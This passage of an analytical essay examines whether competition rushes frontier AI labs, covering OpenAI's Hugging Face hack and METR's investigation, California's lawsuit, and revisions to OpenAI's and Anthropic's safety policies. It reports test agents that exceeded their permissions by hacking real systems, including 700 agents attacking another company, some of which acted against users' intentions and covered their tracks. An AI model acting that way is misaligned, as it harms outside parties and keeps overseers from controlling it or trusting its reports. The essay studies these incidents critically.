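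Haste is a more plausible cause, though the evidence for it is thin. OpenAI restarted its evaluations within days of the incident on 5 July, before the people in charge understood what the agents had been doing. In its published account, OpenAI does not say who made that decision or whether a deadline influenced it. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) complained that OpenAI's report showed little reflection on decision-making or safety culture.

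METR's investigation could not fill that gap. Wijk and colleagues concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside their remit. They spent six days at the company and relied on "often-unreliable AI agents" to help read more than a thousand very long transcripts. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to AI models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. These limits create less doubt about what the agents involved in the incident did, which the transcripts record in detail, than about why OpenAI's staff did not stop them.

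The break-in does not fit the definition of a rushed deployment. OpenAI had not released the main model, and there is no public evidence that anyone asked for a pause and was overruled by a manager who wanted to move quickly. Poor communication could explain much of what happened. The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May.

### California's lawsuit

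On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face hack, which he called "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and rapid model development before safety, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). In its announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office accused the company of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public.

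Bonta alleges in his complaint that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents. Xinhua reported that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than published material and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

The number 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the incidents were and how many tests OpenAI ran. The July experiments alone launched tens of thousands of agents, so incidents may be rare, but one of them involved 700 agents attacking another company. The gap between 80 and 27 is more troubling, because outsiders cannot judge how careful a developer is if it reports only a third of its failures. OpenAI may have had defensible reasons for leaving some incidents out, for example if they were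 trivial or still under investigation.

OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". The claim about other labs is largely right. According to The Decoder, a May 2026 METR report on the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and some of the agents covered their tracks. Axios reported that in the weeks after the July attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their own models had hacked real systems during tests.

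But the reply doesn't address the charge that OpenAI ignored its own warnings. Several companies could have the same problem because it is technically difficult, or because competition makes all of them test with too few precautions, as race models predict. To show that haste was the cause at OpenAI, Bonta would need messages or testimony, which a trial might produce, about why staff kept the evaluation running in June and restarted it in July.

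Bonta is suing the OpenAI Foundation and its operating company under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But a judge might count violations quite differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. A court order on how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company more than the fines. Florida's earlier suit concerns a product that people used, so the two states accuse OpenAI of putting speed first at different stages of its work.

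### Safety promises that depend on rivals

The frontier developers have published rules for themselves about which safeguards a dangerous model needs. OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed theirs to take account of what their competitors do.

OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025, the same month the Financial Times reported that the company had cut its testing to days. The framework covers AI abilities that could cause severe harm, such as help with biological weapons. In announcing the update, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other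 developer's.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause at the time. The conditions are better than none, especially the promise to announce any change, but they become easier to meet as the rival becomes more reckless. Once a dangerous system is on the market, OpenAI can argue that a second one adds little to the risk. And a company can lower its standards a lot and still be more careful than a competitor that has almost none. The argument for the clause is that strict rules at OpenAI do little good if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. In 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

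Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the original 2023 version, it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company publishes goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". Every three to six months, it also publishes detailed reports on the risks of its models, which outside experts must review in some circumstances.

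Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the revision:

- Its thresholds for dangerous abilities turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a confident claim that they were safe but did not show that they were dangerous. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results.
- Governments had moved slowly, and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.
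- Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

The latest text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), puts more weight on competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. It acknowledges that this has not happened yet. It promises to follow its stricter recommendations if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

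Armstrong and colleagues' race model gives this reasoning some support, because a team with a bitter rival gains nothing by being careful alone. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none will pause. The argument also depends on the world being safer with Anthropic at the frontier, which any company would like to believe about itself.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such promises worthless. A promise to pause is useful mainly because it binds a company when pausing becomes expensive, so it offers little protection if the company can rewrite it at that point. However, the rule depended on unclear thresholds and unattainable security, so it was likely to fail anyway, and Anthropic changed it openly before reaching the highest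 levels.

Competition clearly influenced both changes. Firstpost quoted Anthropic as attributing the removal of the pause to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Both companies assume that models will become dangerous and that rivals will release them anyway, and this reasoning doesn't depend on exaggerating what AI can do. Talk of a race may still have contributed indirectly, since it helped create the political climate that Anthropic gave as one of its reasons.

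Anthropic could drop its promise to pause and still test every model thoroughly, so the weaker promise does not by itself show that deployment is rushed. The change matters when testing finds a problem that Anthropic cannot fix quickly. The old policy required a delay in that case, but the new one lets the company decide.

### Restraint by order and by choice

Frontier developers also held back some of their work in 2026, in some cases because of government intervention. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) discusses both episodes.

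Anthropic's withdrawal was involuntary. OpenAI's limited release was voluntary in form, but OpenAI had just watched the government remove a competitor's models and had good reason to agree. Pre-release access is also voluntary in form. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" that would let the government examine top models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the Lawfare analysis describes the result as licensing in practice. A compulsory 30-day wait would make speed less valuable for every company it covered, an effect no single developer can achieve by waiting alone.

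On 29 September several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). On 3 December, Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported the first deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have a common standard. An auditor with access to OpenAI in June might have asked why nobody was monitoring the cybersecurity tests, but only if the audit covered internal testing as well as products.

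OpenAI's response to the July break-in was more voluntary. It paused part of the training of its latest models, moved staff to safety and security work, and delayed the release of a model called Astra. At the end of August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI now requires monitoring for tests that give its more capable models access to tools. It also expects staff to halt any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. No regulator had ordered the pause, although several state attorneys general were asking questions by then.

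OpenAI said that the pause had delayed its research at significant cost, so the company did more than promise restraint. Like Uber's pause after the death in Tempe, OpenAI's followed an accident that had made the danger obvious. The pause was temporary, and OpenAI introduced a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Platformer reported that METR's findings had started a discussion about whether lawmakers should create ways to pace the development of frontier models. With such measures, a cautious company would not have to slow down alone.

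The clearest case of voluntary restraint came on 5 December. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government first, and they withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

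No published order required the companies to withhold the details, though the government may have asked them to privately. A belief that the models were powerful made both companies more careful, contrary to the argument that hype leads to rushed deployment. The companies also gave up fairly little by withholding the details. They lost some scientific credit, but the announcement still advertised what their models could do, and neither company said it would delay a product.
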